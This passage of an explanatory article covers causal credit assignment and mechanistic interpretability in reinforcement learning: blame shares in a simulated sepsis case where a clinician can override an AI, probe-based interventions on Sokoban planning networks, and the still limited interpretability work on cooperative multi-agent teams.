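In the main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis. The AI recommends one of eight treatments at each step, and the clinician can override it. One patient's treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. The later choices of the clinician and the AI account for 45.6% of the override's effect, and changes in the patient's condition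 account for 54.4%.

The split could matter for assigning blame. A clinician may be able to foresee how a drug will affect the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI system will change its recommendations. Leaving out the AI's share would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

The researchers also examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have prevented a failure. The AI's average share of the effect rose as the clinician overrode it less often, as one would expect. This is a useful check, but the researchers had no independent measure of the correct shares.

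A second experiment shows how easily one could misread a share of zero. A language model instructed two agents that delivered objects in a grid world. When the researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that agent to a different destination. The language model's share was still zero because it could not act on the grid itself. The method credited the whole effect passing through the agents to the one that carried the object, although that agent was following the new instruction.

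These results depend on Triantafyllou and colleagues' assumption of *noise monotonicity*, which restricts how the random events of a recorded episode carry over from one action to another. As in the earlier example of the dry and wet cells, observations alone cannot show that the assumption is wrong, because models that satisfy it can reproduce the observed behaviour of any environment of this kind.

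A simulator like FLARE could run the mixed case directly. One would first replay the moment with the new action and record what all agents do afterwards. One would then replay it with the old action and the same random numbers, forcing the agents to repeat what was recorded. The result would still depend on how the simulator assigns random numbers to events.

The decomposition can show that the AI would have recommended something else, but not what about the patient would have changed its recommendation.

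### Which observations change the choice

Moving the fire in the simulator tests whether an aircraft responds to the fire, but not which information the aircraft uses. Its input includes the map around it and a coarse summary of the whole fire, and moving the fire changes both. Editing only the summary would separate their effects. However, the policy would then receive a map and a summary that contradict each other, which never happened in training, so an odd response might be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

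One can also search for a change that makes the agent choose differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a method that generates an earlier situation in which the agent would have taken the action a user expected. In a study, these examples made participants significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified settings like grid worlds and Atari games.

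Recordings alone are less reliable for this purpose. If most fires reach the same ridge at about the same time, the fixed-route aircraft's drops will correlate with the fire's position even though the aircraft ignores the fire.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of statistical dependence in 37 cooperative tasks. In all of them, an agent's history helped predict its action beyond what its current observation revealed. But agents with memory collected significantly more reward than agents without it in only 16 of the tasks, so much of the history that seemed to matter may have been unnecessary for success. The researchers note that their measures describe statistical dependence, not causes.

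Even a careful experiment with observations can leave several explanations open. For example, one aircraft might always fly to the nearest flame, while another plans a route several steps ahead. If both make the same choices in every fire tested, telling them apart requires either testing a fire in which they would choose differently or examining the network's internals.

### What researchers found inside a Sokoban agent

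A *mechanistic explanation* describes the computation inside a policy that produces its actions, and researchers test it by changing that computation. Some of the most detailed work is on agents trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network called DRC. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules, but its play suggested that it planned ahead. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the 8-by-8 board with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move.

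The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. One probe used the 32 numbers at a square to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another used them to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did much better than probes given the board itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as if the network were improving a plan.

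A probe can find information that the network never uses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed those activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board, which is better evidence that the network uses the information.

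Bush and colleagues ran a similar test. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. For each class a probe distinguishes, such as "left" or "never", it has a set of 32 weights. The researchers added these weights to the memory at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the memory at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's weights for class $k$. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The test succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added weights of similar size from untrained probes:

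| Route changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route | Untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box | Untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results varied widely, so some arbitrary changes also sent the agent along the longer route. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer. In the third layer, the gap is large for both kinds of route, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the routes the probes decoded.

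*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes another network of the same design more simply, without using probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels.

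They also traced how the network's weights build a route:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other weights extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this in one level, both routes remained active.

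This account led to a successful prediction far outside the training conditions. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and much larger boards require longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level. The explanation is still partial because they could not interpret 21 of the channels.

### When the scored values choose the action

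The Sokoban network also has a critic, which reads the same memory as the part that chooses moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates the value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, its output summarises the plan but, like that of COMA's critic, does not select the move.

The researchers compare the path channels to a value function because the channels' numbers favour some moves over others. But these numbers do not include the game's penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. So the agent's preference for short routes does not come from predicting a lower total penalty, even though that explanation would fit its behaviour.

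In VDN, QMIX and SHAQ, by contrast, the agent acts on the scored values, so they are part of how it decides. Suppose a crew's values are 5.0 for digging, 4.8 for retreating and 3.0 for waiting. The crew digs because that value is highest, and it would dig even if retreating actually saved ten more cells than digging. The fact that the values determine the choice is therefore not evidence that they match the effects of the actions.

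A display that shows only the 5.0 leaves out the comparison with 4.8, which decided the choice. Showing every action's value is more informative, especially while someone changes the observation. If moving the fire lowers the value of digging to 4.85, the crew still digs, but we can see that it has almost switched.

That still doesn't explain why digging has the highest value. If the two aircraft chose their actions this way, both could give the drop a value of 5, one because flames were nearby and the other because it had reached a certain point on its route.

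### How much work exists on teams

In early 2025, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called interpretability "anecdotal" in their field and listed methods such as tracing circuits inside agents as future work. More recent studies cover parts of the problem:

- Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to cook with partners of different abilities in the game Overcooked. Probes could read a partner's speed at each task from the agent's memory. They did so most accurately when the agent had trained with many partners and could decide which task its partner worked on. The agents also tended to assign partners to the tasks they were faster at, which suggests that they used this information.
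- *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds readable concepts about cooperation into a value decomposition network, and a person can overwrite them. The concepts feed into the prediction of the team's value, so overwriting one tests that prediction more directly than any agent's choice.
- *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for groups among twelve agents by measuring how much their internal states have in common. This concerns which agents belong together, and not how any of them chooses.
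- *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) removes selected information from the activations of language models that play games with one another, then lets them play on, so that the players can respond to the change.

None of these gives an account of a cooperative team as detailed as the one for Sokoban, and a search for recent work found no other that does. According to *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (July 2026), existing methods for summarising whole policies are limited to small single-agent settings and mostly translate policies into rules without explaining where the behaviour comes from.

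### Whether a causal effect is already an explanation

For many purposes, a tested effect is a sufficient explanation. An investigator who asks why a forest burned may need to know only that an aircraft dropped the last of its water on soaked ground and that dropping it elsewhere would have stopped the fire. In the sepsis example, one can discuss the clinician's responsibility without examining the AI's network. Researchers also use "explanation" in this sense. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes methods that explain an action by its expected results, such as the probability of success after each option. A mechanistic account can even be irrelevant, since knowing how the Sokoban network builds routes does not tell a player which push ruined the level.

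*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, reserving the term "mechanistic interpretability" for falsifiable explanations that follow the causal process inside the network from beginning to end. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds that good explanations compress many observations by using regularities in them. A list of credits compresses observations poorly. A thousand correct credits for the fixed-route aircraft would not tell us where it will fly in the next fire, but the sentence "it flies the same route every time" would.

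The two sides are partly answering different questions: why the drop made a difference to the fire, and why the policy led the aircraft to drop water there. Credit scores address only the first, so presenting them as the agent's reasons is misleading. Finding a fault can require answering both. Replay would show that the fixed-route aircraft's drop was useful, but an engineer who stopped there would miss that the aircraft ignores the fire.

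However, one can sometimes predict behaviour in new situations without knowing the internal computation. Moving the fire to twenty places would reveal the fixed route, and one could then predict the aircraft's path in similar fires with some confidence. Such predictions become less certain as the new situation differs more from those tested, for example on a map four times as wide. Knowing the mechanism helps most in those cases, as it did on the 40-by-40 board, but predictions based on it can also fail if the new situation depends on a part of the network that nobody has understood.
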